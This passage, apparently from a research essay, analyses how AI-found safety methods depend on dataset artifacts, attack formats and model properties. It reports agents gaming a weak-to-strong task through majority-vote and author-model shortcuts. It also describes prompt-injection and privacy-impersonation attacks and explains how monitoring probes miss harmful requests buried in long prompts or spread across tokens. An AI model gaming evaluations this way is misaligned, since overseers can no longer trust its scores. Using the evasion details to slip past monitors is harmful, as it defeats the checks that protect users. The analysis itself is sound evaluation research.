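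Fomin tried several standard remedies, including rebalancing the data and removing the directions in the model's activations that identify the dataset, but none closed the gap. The directions that identify a dataset partly overlap with those that signal an attack, so an ablation that deletes the artifact can also remove some of the useful signal, a problem that editing the prompts avoids.

### Shortcuts that agents found in mathematics and code

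AI agents are good at finding artifacts too. When the agents in the weak-to-strong study worked directly on checking math and code solutions, they found ways to score well that used neither the weak teacher's labels nor the stronger student's abilities, so Wen and colleagues kept these two tasks out of the main search.

An agent working on math problems noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct. Suppose the dataset has eight solutions to one problem, where five end in 42 and the other three end in 36, 40 and 41. The agent can mark the five as correct and the three as wrong without reading the reasoning in any of them.

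For the code task, Wen and colleagues had taken solutions from several language models so that one model's style would not give away the label. An agent got around this precaution by grouping the solutions by the model that wrote them and working out which groups contained more correct ones. If one model is right 80 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent, marking all of the first model's solutions correct and all of the second's wrong gives 75 per cent accuracy, assuming equal numbers of solutions from each.

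Both tasks had an out-of-distribution test split, and methods that exploited such patterns did well on it. This seems to be because the split changed only the problems. The mathematics problems came from a large training collection in one split and from the AIME competition in the other, while the code problems became harder but came from the same source. The shortcuts depend on how many solutions there are for each problem and which models wrote them, and Wen and colleagues describe no change in either. Harder problems don't hide a model's coding style, and the most frequent answer is still a good guide unless the models start making the same mistake.

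A test exposes an artifact only if it changes the process that produced it. Simple edits could do that here, though Wen and colleagues report none of these tests:

| Pattern | Edit that removes it | Where the shortcut should fail | Where it should still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most frequent answer is correct | Include the correct answer and the commonest wrong one equally often | Problems with one solution each, or with a widely shared mistake | New problems with many sampled solutions |
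| The author model predicts correctness | Balance correct and incorrect solutions for each author model | Solutions from a single model or unfamiliar models | Harder problems with the same author models |

The researchers had already balanced correct and incorrect code solutions at every difficulty level, so the second edit would have been a small extension of that. But they would have needed to know about the pattern first, and they write that none of them predicted these hacks before running the agents.

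Agreement between several attempts is the less arbitrary of the two shortcuts, because it is some evidence that an answer is correct even outside this dataset. A link between author and correctness depends heavily on which models the researchers happened to choose. Agents also wrote and ran unit tests on the code solutions. This bypasses the supervision problem but doesn't rely on an artifact, because running a program is a reasonable way to check it in any dataset.

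Wen and colleagues recommend using several datasets during the search and testing the resulting methods on entirely new ones. But a new dataset of code solutions from the same few models could have the same flaw.

### Format dependencies in prompt-injection defences

Prompt injection is a natural place to look for format dependencies because the same malicious instruction can reach a model in many ways. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) show how to isolate one. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to obey the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, and to treat the user's message purely as data. The roughly 2,300 training examples contained no attacks, but the tests did, including two sets from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players attack a model that guards an access code.

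The first round of training raised the success rate on both Tensor Trust sets from 4 to 33 per cent. Among the failures, the researchers noticed that the model obeyed a user's request for a grammar check, a kind of task that resembled the system prompts in its training data. They suspected that the model identified instructions by the type of task. To test this, they swapped the contents of the system prompt and the user's message. A model that separated the two roles should have produced a different output, but the outputs barely changed.

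Adding swapped examples to the training data raised the model's success rate to 96 per cent against Tensor Trust's extraction attacks, which try to make the model reveal its system prompt. Against hijacking attacks, which try to make it reply "Access Granted", the rate rose to 72 per cent. The improvement supports the explanation, although extra training data might also have helped for other reasons.

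The researchers found a second dependency by putting harmless filler, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the key instruction. Accuracy on a simple password-checking task fell from 100 per cent to below 50 per cent. The meaning of the filler might have distracted the model, so they replaced the filler with blank tokens. Then they added no text and changed only the numbers that encode each token's position. The model became less reliable in both cases, which suggests that it depended on the instruction being close to the start. Each edit left fewer alternative explanations. The researchers suspected distance after the first failure, but before they ran the two tests that isolated it.

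Detectors can also depend on the form of the malicious text. *WAInjectBench*, a benchmark for agents that browse the web, reports that some detectors catch attacks with explicit written instructions fairly well but largely miss attacks without them. If a detector needs an explicit instruction, it should fail on a page that misleads the agent with a false statement, such as a notice that the payment form has moved.

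### The search scored on one prompt-injection benchmark

Chen and colleagues ran a prompt-injection search scored on a single benchmark to check whether scoring on several benchmarks was what made their methods transfer. The search may have produced an AI-found example of a format dependency. Its winning method did well on Open Prompt Injection and InjecAgent but not on Tensor Trust, possibly because of how the benchmarks are laid out.

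Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) built Open Prompt Injection from seven ordinary tasks and five kinds of attack. In a typical case, an application asks a model to classify a review, and an attacker has added an instruction to the review to do another task. InjecAgent puts the instruction in a tool's output. In an example that Fomin reproduces, a user asks for details of a laptop, and the product description contains a request to email the user's search history to a stranger. In Tensor Trust, the attacker's text is the entire user input.

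| Benchmark | Headroom closed | Attacker's goal | Location of attacker's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection | 70.9% | Make the model do another task | Inside the data for the original task |
| InjecAgent | 69.4% | Make the agent take a harmful action | Inside a tool's output |
| Tensor Trust hijacking | 2.0% | Get the reply "Access Granted" | The whole user input |
| Tensor Trust extraction | −11.9% | Reveal the system prompt | The whole user input |

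The InjecAgent result is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' conclusion that what the method found is "specific to one benchmark's surface", and they leave it out of that argument. InjecAgent has different scenarios from Open Prompt Injection, and it is the benchmark that the study held out in its main prompt-injection search. By that standard alone, the single-benchmark method would have passed. (The single-benchmark jailbreak searches had no comparable success, as their winners gained almost nothing on average on unseen benchmarks.)

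The Tensor Trust scores don't show much harm either. If each of these tests had 200 examples, the study's rough average, and the untrained model scored 50 per cent, the standard error of the headroom closed would be about 10 percentage points. The −11.9 per cent could therefore easily be sampling error, but the gap of about 70 points between the two pairs of benchmarks is much too large for that.

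The InjecAgent gain might still be misleading. The benchmark's score rises when attacks fail, and an attack will fail if the model has stopped using tools properly. The study's capability check doesn't cover tool use. General damage to the model would probably have raised the Tensor Trust scores too, because a model that produces nonsense neither grants access nor reveals its prompt, but damage to tool use alone would not have raised them. Measuring how often the model completes the user's original request would show whether it can still use tools.

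If the gain is real, the method may depend on the attacker's text being embedded in other material that the model has to process. This is speculation based on the benchmarks' layouts. Chen and colleagues do not propose it, and they do not describe the winning method in enough detail to check it. It is somewhat plausible because Open Prompt Injection and InjecAgent both give the model a legitimate task to continue after ignoring the instruction, so a method that trained the model to stick to its original task could work in both. In Tensor Trust, the model has only the attack to respond to.

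The comparison can't establish this, because both the attackers' goals and the format differ. Tensor Trust's attacks also come from human players, who may use tricks missing from Open Prompt Injection.

### A format-swapping ablation

A researcher could separate the effect of an attack's format from the effect of its goal by delivering the same attacks in both formats. Each test should use the same trained model, because the aim is to find what the finished model depends on.

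For Open Prompt Injection, the system prompt might be an instruction to classify the sentiment of a review. In the embedded version, the attacker's instruction follows an ordinary review, as it does now. In the other version, the attacker's instruction is the whole message, and the correct response is still to classify its sentiment. For Tensor Trust hijacking, the system prompt is an instruction to grant access only if a message contains the right password. The attack can be the whole message, as it is now, or appear in the middle of an ordinary email.

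| Attack | Delivery | Known result | Expected if format matters | Expected if goal matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection | Embedded | 70.9% | High | High |
| Open Prompt Injection | Whole message | None | Near 0 | High |
| Tensor Trust hijacking | Whole message | 2.0% | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Tensor Trust hijacking | Embedded | None | High | Near 0 |

The two rows without a known result can distinguish between the explanations. Intermediate scores in both would suggest that format and goal both matter. If the human players' tricks explain the difference, the results should look like the last column, so a further version would need to rewrite the Tensor Trust attacks in plain language.

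The same swap doesn't suit InjecAgent. If the request to email someone's search history came from the user instead of a tool, obeying it could be right, so the edit would change the correct answer as well as the format. It would be better to put the Tensor Trust attacks into a tool's output and leave InjecAgent's attacks where they are.

Embedding an attack in an email also makes the message longer and moves the attack further from the start. As Wang, Jiang and colleagues found with the system prompt, position alone can change how a model treats an instruction. A third version should therefore surround the attack with blank filler of the same length as the email text. If the filler works as well as the email, the method depends on length or position, not on embedding.

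The researcher also has to run the untrained model on every version. An attack may be less effective in the middle of an email even without any defence, and a researcher who compared the new score with the old baseline would wrongly credit the method for that. If the untrained model already resists nearly all the embedded attacks, the researcher will need stronger ones to measure the method's effect. The researcher should run both models on the same messages without an attack, to check that the trained model still does its job.

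A clear result would indicate which domains the method will fail in. If the method depends on attacks being embedded in outside content, it should protect an assistant that reads emails or web pages, but not a customer-service bot whose users type the attacks themselves. Gandalf, another game in which players try to extract a password, would be a good test of the predicted failure, and BIPIA, a collection of embedded attacks, would be a good test of the predicted success. If the method depends on the attacker's goal instead, it should fail on attempts to extract a secret or force a fixed reply wherever the attacker puts them, including in an email.

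## Methods that depend on properties of one model

A method tuned on one model can depend on a particular property of that model, and editing the prompts will not reveal the dependency. To find it, a researcher has to identify what the method takes from the model. The method may carry over a fixed set of numbers, compute new numbers for each model, or need the model to be good at a particular task.

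### Fixed objects, recipes and abilities

A probe scores a text by computing w · h + b, where h is the model's activation on the text and w and b are learned in training. Suppose that in model A, harmful texts have the activation (3, 0) and harmless ones have (−3, 0). A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 gives them scores of 3 and −3. Model B might represent the same distinction in the second coordinate, as (0, 3) and (0, −3). The copied probe would then score every text 0, even though model B's activations separate the texts just as well.

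A recipe that trains a new probe on model B would find w = (0, 1) and work as well as before. It would fail only if model B lacked the distinction or represented it in a form the recipe can't find, such as harmful texts forming a ring around the harmless ones, which no single direction can separate. The steered teacher for sycophancy is a recipe, because the agents submitted training programs rather than finished directions.

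Some methods depend on a model's abilities rather than its coordinates. For example, a method that trains a model on its own answers works only if some of those answers are good.

| What the method needs | Example | Model change that should break it | Model change it should survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed object from one model | A copied probe or steering direction | Different internal coordinates, even in an equally capable model | None that moves the coordinates much |
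| A representation that the recipe can find | A program that computes a new direction in each model | A model that lacks the property or represents it in another form | Different coordinates or a different size |
| An ability | Training on the model's own answers | A model that is too weak at the task | A more capable model of any design |

A model can be good at one task and poor at another, so a method's dependence on an ability may first show up when the method is used on a new task with the same model.

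### The transfer from chat to mathematics and code

Wen and colleagues give this explanation for the failure on code in the weak-to-strong study, where they tried two chat methods on mathematics and code without redesigning them. Anthropic reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the performance gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still double the best human-tuned result. The other method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but "made matters worse" on code, which presumably means it scored below 0.

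The explanation given after the result was that the second method relied on the student's zero-shot predictions, which were weak on code. Wen and colleagues do not report predicting the result before the transfer or running an ablation that isolates the zero-shot predictions.

The researchers' evidence for the weakness is a baseline test. Before the agents started, they prompted the untrained student on all three tasks and scored its answers by performance gap recovered, which depends on the teacher as well as the student. Suppose the student's zero-shot accuracy is 70 per cent on both mathematics and code. If the teacher gets 60 per cent on mathematics and the ceiling is 80, the zero-shot score is 0.5. If the teacher gets 68 per cent on code and the ceiling is 88, the score is only 0.1. The method may therefore need zero-shot predictions that are accurate, or it may need them to be clearly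 better than the teacher's labels. These two conditions would lead to different predictions about whether the method will work in a domain where student and teacher are both good.

The best method also lost half its score on code, so code may be hard for both methods. But its lead grew from 0.19 on mathematics to more than 0.47 on code. Zero-shot reliance could explain the wider lead without explaining the whole drop.

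Wen and colleagues don't name the method that failed. The description fits one of their published examples, EM Posterior, which scored 0.78 on chat. It treats the untrained student's preference as a starting estimate and updates it with the teacher's label, using Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives an 80 per cent chance that reply A is better, while the teacher, whose labels are right 60 per cent of the time, chooses B. The updated probability of A is

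(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73

The method therefore overrides the teacher's labels. If the student were equally confident on code but right only half the time, the method would replace many correct labels with random guesses, which could leave the trained student worse than its teacher. But Anthropic describes the two transferred methods as the agents' top two, and at least one other published example scored higher than EM Posterior, so EM Posterior may not be one of them.

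### Degrading the zero-shot signal

An ablation on mathematics could have turned this explanation into an advance prediction. The researchers would first measure zero-shot accuracy on a small labelled sample of each task. Suppose it is 75 per cent on mathematics and 58 per cent on code. Reversing a random 34 per cent of the mathematics predictions would lower their accuracy to 58 per cent, since 0.75 − 0.34 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.58. The researchers would then run the full method with the degraded predictions, keeping the teacher's labels, the problems and the student's starting weights unchanged.

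If zero-shot accuracy explains the failure, degrading the zero-shot predictions should lower the score on mathematics from 0.75 to around 0 or below. Testing intermediate levels of accuracy would show where the method stops helping. If it stopped helping at 65 per cent accuracy, the researchers could record a prediction that it will fail on code before training anything there. They should also degrade the same predictions in the best method. If that method makes little use of them, its score should stay near 0.94.

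Random reversals may be too easy a test. The student's real mistakes on code could be concentrated in similar programs, and a method that compares several signals might filter out scattered errors but not clustered ones. A second version should therefore reverse the predictions for whole groups of similar problems. Both versions should leave the student's stated confidence unchanged, because a method may give more weight to confident predictions.

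Degrading the predictions doesn't make the student worse at learning mathematics, so this test helps separate the effect of inaccurate predictions from the effect of what the student can learn. If the method still works at 58 per cent accuracy, it may fail on code because of what the student can learn from the labels. The reverse test would be to correct enough of the zero-shot predictions on code to reach 75 per cent accuracy, then check whether the method recovers. Because this test uses true labels, it can only help diagnose the failure, not improve the method.

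Wen and colleagues suggest that a method that relies on a strong model's zero-shot ability might fail on small models, but they don't test this. Testing the method on a smaller student would usefully complement the code result, because it would change the model's ability while keeping the task the same.

### How the consistency-probe method works

Some of the agents' methods use the student's activations instead of its answers. One of these methods scored 0.93 on chat by combining a probe with an evolution strategy, which improves a model by trying random changes to its weights. Wen and colleagues give enough pseudocode to follow this method.

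The method runs the student on every pair of replies in both orders and records its activations at each layer. It then trains a probe on each layer with Contrastive Consistency Search (CCS), which uses no labels. CCS searches for a direction that gives opposite answers when the replies swap places, as a judgement of quality should. The method keeps the layer where the probe fits best. CCS doesn't determine which end of the direction means "better", so the method chooses the end that agrees with the weak teacher on most examples.

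The probe's answers are then used to set each example's weight, which determines how often it appears in training. If the probe and the teacher agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, it is a small fraction of the lower one. For example, if the confidences are 0.9 and 0.7 and the fraction is 0.1, the weight is 0.9 when they agree and 0.07 when they disagree. The student trains briefly on the teacher's labels for this reweighted set.

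Next, the evolution strategy adjusts a small set of added weights. It tries each random change in both directions and moves towards whichever does better on 200 unlabelled training examples, according to this fitness score:

swap consistency = 1 − | p(original order) − (1 − p(swapped order)) |

fitness = average of swap consistency × | 2p − 1 |

Here p is the student's probability that the reply listed first is better. If p is 0.9 in the original order and 0.2 after the swap, the consistency is 0.9. The fitness, calculated with p from the original order, is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A student that gives 0.9 in both orders prefers whichever reply comes first, and its fitness is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The method repeats the whole process with 16 random seeds, trims the extreme results, and combines the rest.

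The fitness score does not measure quality directly. A student that always picks the longer reply with 99 per cent confidence gets a fitness of 0.98, close to the maximum, because the length comparison also reverses when the replies swap places. The method therefore seems to depend on the student representing quality more prominently than any other feature that reverses in the same way. This is an inference from the pseudocode, and Wen and colleagues report no test of it.

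The method should therefore fail if a researcher first fine-tunes the student to say which reply is longer. The probe should find length, and the reweighting should remove most examples in which the teacher prefers the shorter reply. Nothing in the evolution strategy would undo the damage. A control student should get the same amount of fine-tuning on ordinary text. If the method fails on both students, the cause is fine-tuning itself rather than learning to judge length.

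A researcher could also check the condition in any new student with little effort, by comparing the probe's answers with about 100 correct labels. If the answers correlate more strongly with length or politeness than with those labels, the researcher should predict that the method will fail.

### How Overlap Density works

Overlap Density also recomputes what it needs from each student. The embeddings used for its four signals come from a frozen layer. To judge whether a label is predictable, the method splits the data into parts and trains the simple classifier on all but one of them, so an example's own label is never used to predict it. The confidence signal is highest for examples where the teacher's confidence is about 89 per cent because, according to the pseudocode, a label with very high confidence may come from a shortcut and one with very low confidence is probably noise. The method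 then puts the four signals on a common scale, computes their weighted sum, and selects the top half of the examples.

The name comes from Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, but the method is different. In their account, some examples contain an easy pattern that the weak teacher can use, some contain a hard pattern that only the strong student can use, and some contain both. The teacher labels the overlapping examples correctly by using the easy pattern, and the student can learn the hard pattern from those labels. The student can then handle examples that contain only the hard pattern, where the teacher's labels are unreliable. Overlap density is the share of examples that contain both patterns. If only 300 of a dataset's 10,000 examples contain both, the student effectively has 300 examples from which to learn the hard pattern.

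To estimate the overlap, Shin and colleagues set aside the examples on which the teacher has low confidence, since these probably contain only the hard pattern, and then search the rest for examples with similar embeddings. The AI-found method doesn't make this comparison. It favours examples with predictable labels in crowded regions, which could well contain only the easy pattern. Only its preference for moderate confidence might make it less likely to select such examples.

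The name "Overlap Density" is therefore a poor guide to what the method needs. Shin and colleagues' theory implies that weak-to-strong training in general should struggle where overlap is rare, and in their synthetic experiment a student with very few overlapping examples risked doing worse even on easy patterns. But these findings give no reason to expect Overlap Density to fail where another weak-to-strong method succeeds.

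Two of the method's signals reward labels that fit the student's embeddings, which suggests a more specific condition. The embeddings must group examples by the right answer and not by whatever misleads the teacher. Otherwise, the teacher's wrong labels will also fit the embeddings, and the method will select them.

A further inference is that the method should fail on a student whose embeddings organise examples the way the teacher does. The researcher can test this without changing the student that the method trains, because Overlap Density uses the embeddings only to choose examples. The researcher would first train one copy of the student on all the teacher's labels, including the mistakes, and take the embeddings from that copy. They would then train a fresh copy on the examples chosen using those embeddings.

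If the inference is right, more wrong labels will reach the top half and the final score will fall. A comparison run with randomly reassigned embeddings should do about as well as training on a random balanced half, since embeddings without information can't favour the teacher's mistakes. If the copied teacher's embeddings are harmful, and not just uninformative, the first run should score lower than the comparison run.

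### Rerunning methods on larger models

The ten-failures study gives the broadest evidence on changes of model. Chen and colleagues ran one selected method for each failure on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the original, and every method still beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. In six cases the larger model came from the same family, as when a deception method moved from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. The other four crossed families:

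| Alignment failure | Original model | Larger model | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power seeking | Llama, 3 billion parameters | Phi, 14 billion | 4.7 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo, 7 billion | Phi, 14 billion | 2 |
| Social bias | Olmo, 7 billion | Phi, 14 billion | 2 |
| Jailbreaks | Phi, 3.8 billion | Olmo, 7 billion | 1.8 |

The cross-family results are good evidence that the methods do not depend on one model's coordinates or on the habits of one developer's models. In the Petri audits, which were not used to choose the methods, the larger models also scored no higher for bad behaviour than the untrained models.

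Moving a method to a larger model means rerunning its training program, so the larger model generates its own training data and the program recomputes any steering direction. The test shows that the training programs work on more than one model, but not whether a probe or direction from the small model would work in the large one. A company that copied one across would need to test that separately.

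Rerunning a program also does not show which of its parts still work. Many of the jailbreak methods combined ordinary safety training with an edit to a direction associated with refusal. If the edit did nothing in the larger model, the safety training might still produce a gain. Replacing the computed direction with a random one on both models would show whether the edit still helps.

The larger models are a lenient test of whether a method depends on the model's ability. About 74 per cent of the study's methods build training data from the target model's own outputs, and a larger model will usually produce better outputs. A method may instead fail on a less capable model. For example, the highest-scoring deception method trains the model to correct a false statement in a passage, such as a claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and to accept the true capital in a nearly identical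 passage. The passages differ only in whether the statement is true, so a model that doesn't know the capital could only memorise the answers, not learn the general rule.

This method should therefore work less well on a model that knows fewer of the facts in its training passages. A researcher could measure that knowledge in a range of smaller models before training, then run the program on each. Chen and colleagues report no transfers to smaller models. They also avoided this kind of failure when choosing the original targets, by excluding any model that scored below 0.05 on a safety benchmark, because such a score might reflect a missing capability.

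Further training also changes a model, and Anthropic notes in its summary that the researchers did not test whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The agents also improved models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, but they searched for new methods on those models, so the results don't show whether methods transfer from one model to another.

### A privacy defence on other models

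Zhang and Yang (2025), in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, found a defence that lost much of its advantage on some other models. The defence is a set of written instructions, so it can depend on the model's ability to carry them out. It doesn't depend on internal coordinates, because any chat model can read the instructions.

In each simulation, an AI agent holds someone's private information, and a second agent tries to obtain it by email or another messaging application. A language model reads records of these conversations and rewrites the attacker's instructions to increase the leaks, then rewrites the defender's instructions to reduce them. The search used five scenarios, and GPT-4.1-mini ran all the agents. Zhang and Yang measure the result by leak velocity, which is 100 per cent if the defender reveals everything in its first action, lower if the leaks come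 later, and 0 if it reveals nothing.

The search first produced attackers that falsely claimed to have the person's consent. It answered them with a rule that the defender must get explicit confirmation from that person. The next attackers impersonated the person, sending the confirmation from their own accounts. The final defence is a detailed protocol that moves through set stages and checks the sender's identity at each one. Zhang and Yang then changed the defender's model and kept GPT-4.1-mini as the attacker:

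| Model running the defender | Leak velocity with the consent rule | Leak velocity with the detailed protocol |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (original) | 42.2% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.1% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 17.1% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.4% | 11.6% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 11.7% | 11.6% |

The protocol made little or no difference on the last three models. Zhang and Yang "assume" that such detailed instructions only work on models that follow instructions well, which weaker models don't. They offer this explanation after seeing the result, and they report no measure of how well these models follow instructions.

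Low starting leakage may instead explain the results for Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20B. The search had tuned the impersonation attack against GPT-4.1-mini, and the attack worked much less well on these two models even under the old rule, so the protocol had less leakage to prevent. But GPT-4.1 started with even less leakage, and it fell to zero. Comparing Gemini 2.5 Flash with GPT-4.1-nano is more informative, because both started at 17.1 per cent and only Gemini improved. Something about GPT-4.1-nano seems to matter, although the evidence comes from only five scenarios.

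Other results also suggest that the protocol's success depends on the defender's model. With GPT-4.1-mini as the defender, the protocol kept leakage at or below 7.1 per cent whichever model ran the attacks. In 100 new scenarios, leakage against the strongest version of the impersonation attack was 4.9 per cent under the protocol and 32.4 per cent under the consent rule.

GPT-4.1-nano could benefit from simpler instructions because it may follow a short rule better than a long protocol. Zhang and Yang write that the consent rule did not improve on the starting instructions for this model, but their figures show that it cut leakage from 69.1 to 29.3 per cent against the false claims of consent.

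Weak instruction-following is a less convincing explanation for transfer in the other direction. When Zhang and Yang repeated the search with GPT-4.1-nano as the defender, the resulting defence leaked 23.3 per cent against the impersonation attack. They compare this with 7.1 per cent for the original protocol, which suggests that they ran both on GPT-4.1-mini. If so, the stronger model should have easily followed instructions developed on the weaker one. The search may have found worse instructions because the defender was weaker.

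A researcher could test the assumption by shortening the protocol to a single instruction to check that a consent message came from the person's own address before accepting it. If GPT-4.1-nano then leaks less, the protocol was probably too long or complex for it. If it still accepts the fake messages, the researcher could have ordinary software compare the addresses and give the model the result. If that helps, the model can probably follow the rule but doesn't reliably notice an impostor. The defence would then probably fail on any model with the same weakness, however well it follows instructions.

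## From a dependency to a prediction of where the method fails

To test premise 2, that dependencies predict where a method will fail, a researcher needs to state the dependency precisely enough to sort new domains into likely failures and likely successes before anyone runs the method in them. For example, "The defence needs a model that follows instructions well" is too vague to predict anything.

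### The procedure

1. State the dependency as a quantity that someone can measure in a domain without running the method there.
2. Set a threshold for it, either from theory or from ablations that vary the quantity in steps.
3. Measure the quantity in each candidate domain.
4. Record which domains should fail and which should succeed, and what score will count as failure.
5. Run the method in all of them and score the predictions.

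Zero-shot accuracy suits the first step because a researcher can measure it before training anything, whereas measuring the trained student's accuracy requires running the method.

The record has to include successes, since somebody who predicts failure everywhere will be right about every failure. It also has to state in advance what score counts as failure. Otherwise, if a method closes 15 per cent of the headroom in a new domain, a researcher could call that a success or a failure, whichever suits the prediction.

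### Predicting the failures of an averaging probe

Consider an invented probe that gives every harmful token in a prompt a score of +4 and every harmless one −1. It averages these scores, which is called mean pooling, and flags the prompt if the average is above 0. If a share f of the tokens is harmful, then

average score = 4f − (1 − f) = 5f − 1

The average is above 0 only when f is above 0.2, so the probe depends on harmful tokens making up more than a fifth of the prompt. If 30 tokens in a 100-token prompt are harmful, the average is 0.5 and the probe catches the attack. If the same 30 tokens are in a 3,000-token prompt, the average is −0.95 and the probe misses the attack, although it still scores every harmful token correctly.

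A researcher who didn't know the formula could find the threshold by padding a harmful request with harmless text. A request with 30 harmful tokens would escape once the prompt reached 150 tokens. The researcher could then make predictions for eight domains:

| Domain | Harmful tokens | All tokens | Harmful share | Average score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat requests | 30 | 100 | 30% | 0.50 | Success |
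| Search queries | 6 | 10 | 60% | 2.00 | Success |
| Text messages | 10 | 25 | 40% | 1.00 | Success |
| Short emails | 30 | 120 | 25% | 0.25 | Success |
| Long attack manuals | 900 | 3,000 | 30% | 0.50 | Success |
| Poems with one harmful line | 10 | 100 | 10% | −0.50 | Failure |
| Reports with a buried request | 30 | 3,000 | 1% | −0.95 | Failure |
| Code with a buried request | 30 | 900,000 | 0.003% | −1.00 | Failure |

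The manuals and the poems are the most useful rows because they distinguish this theory from a cruder one, that the probe fails on long prompts. The cruder theory predicts failure on the manuals and success on the poems. Both theories make the same predictions for the other domains, so a perfect record on those alone would not be evidence for one over the other.

### Scoring the predictions

Suppose the probe fails in exactly the three predicted domains. There are 56 ways to choose three domains from eight, so someone who knew that three would fail but picked them at random would have a 1 in 56 chance, or about 1.8 per cent, of getting all three right. The chance of getting at least two right is much higher, at 16 in 56, or about 29 per cent.

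These odds assume that the domains are independent. If the three failures were code in three programming languages, a researcher who was right about one would probably be right about all of them. Random guessing is also easy to beat, so a better comparison is a simple rule that predicts failure in the three domains least like the development set. If that rule does equally well, the ablation has added nothing to the prediction.

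The researcher can learn more by recording probabilities. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability of failure and o is 1 if the method fails and 0 if it works, so a lower score is better. Giving the three failures a probability of 0.9 and the five successes 0.1 yields a score of 0.01. If the method works in one domain where failure was predicted and fails in one where success was predicted, the score rises to 0.21. Giving every domain the same probability of 3/8 would score 0.23, so two confident mistakes remove nearly all of the advantage.

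### Changing the pooling changes the prediction

The obvious repair is to use the highest token score instead of the average. The probe then catches the 30 harmful tokens however long the prompt is, but a single harmless token with a mistakenly high score is now enough to cause a false alarm. If this happens independently to one harmless token in 10,000, the chance of a false alarm on a harmless prompt of n tokens is

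1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

The chance of a false alarm is about 1 per cent for a text of 100 tokens and 26 per cent for one of 3,000. The repaired probe should therefore wrongly flag some long harmless texts, and an ablation that measured only missed attacks would make the repair look like a pure improvement.

A compromise is to average the scores over every run of ten consecutive tokens and take the highest average. Two high scores among ten tokens give an average of exactly 0, so a false alarm needs three mistakes within the same ten tokens. But the method would now miss an attack that spreads out its harmful tokens so that no run of ten contains more than two.

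Attention pooling also takes an average, but it learns to give some tokens more weight. If each harmful token counts ten times as much as a harmless one, the 30 harmful tokens hold more than a fifth of the weight until the prompt reaches 1,230 tokens, compared with 150 when all tokens count equally. To hold a fifth of the weight in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, each harmful token would have to count about 7,500 times as much as a harmless one.

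### Long prompts in the Gemini study

Google DeepMind has compared real versions of these designs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to flag requests for help with cyberattacks, mostly without any long prompts in the training data. To test the probes on long harmless prompts, the researchers added whole code repositories to ordinary coding requests. These prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. They made the long attack prompts by placing a harmful request before, after or among the code.

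Even a harmful request of 10,000 tokens, the upper limit for the study's short attacks, would make up only 1.1 per cent of such a prompt. The prompt's length alone is therefore enough to predict that an averaging probe will fail.

| Probe | How it combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Average | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear | Highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
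| Attention | Weighted average | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | Highest token for each head | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| MultiMax | Highest token for each head | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Rolling attention | Highest ten-token weighted average | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| AlphaEvolve, early | Weighted sum of maxima | 7.79% | 1.11% |
| AlphaEvolve, final | Highest and lowest values | 4.76% | 1.72% |

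Most of these probes have several heads that each score the tokens differently, and MultiMax adds up each head's highest score. The first two rows are close to a clean ablation of the pooling, because the moving-average probe is a trained averaging probe with a different final step. That change cut missed attacks from 99.13 to 1.73 per cent and raised false alarms from 0.5 to 13.55 per cent, both in the direction the arithmetic predicts. The third and fourth rows show the same trade-off.

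Kramár and colleagues report no predictions recorded before these tests. Other researchers had already proposed the moving average for long prompts, so the weakness of averaging was not a surprise. Kramár and colleagues' diagnosis of the attention probe is partly wrong. They say it raises too many alarms on long prompts, but in their results it raised no false alarms on those prompts and missed a great many attacks.

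The arithmetic predicts the direction of the effects better than their size. MultiMax flagged 0.3 per cent of short harmless prompts. If those prompts had 10,000 tokens and mistakes were independent, it should have flagged about 24 per cent of prompts 90 times as long, but it flagged 7.76 per cent. By the same reasoning, a version with twenty heads should have flagged about 64 per cent of the longer prompts, but it flagged 82.14 per cent. Mistakes in real text are not independent, so a researcher would need to measure false alarms at several lengths instead of relying on the formula.

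Whether a probe fails on long prompts depends on its training data as well as its pooling. An attention probe whose training data included long prompts missed only 1.34 per cent of long attacks and flagged 1.17 per cent of long harmless prompts, although the training cost 22 times as much. An attention probe therefore depends on prompts being short only if it was trained without long ones, and a prediction made without considering the training data would wrongly expect this probe to fail on long prompts.

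### Where the AlphaEvolve probes fail

An AI system called AlphaEvolve found the last two probes in the table. Its language model repeatedly rewrites a program, using the highest-scoring versions as examples for the next round. Kramár and colleagues started AlphaEvolve from an ordinary attention probe, and it tried about 2,500 designs. They took one design from early in the search and one from the end, and retrained both on the same data as their other probes.

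The early design is MultiMax with a learned weight for each head's maximum. The final design passes its features through adjustable gates and keeps the highest and lowest value of each. Both designs use extremes instead of averages, so by the pooling argument they should miss few long attacks and raise some extra false alarms. Both predictions held, although false alarms stayed below 2 per cent.

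It is unclear how far long prompts were held out from the search. According to the main text, the search score left out false alarms on long prompts. An appendix describes a score that includes them, along with missed long attacks. That score is the largest of several weighted error rates, and flagging 1 per cent of long harmless prompts counted as much as missing 10 per cent of long attacks. If the appendix is right, AlphaEvolve selected designs partly for working on long prompts, so their good results there are not evidence of transfer.

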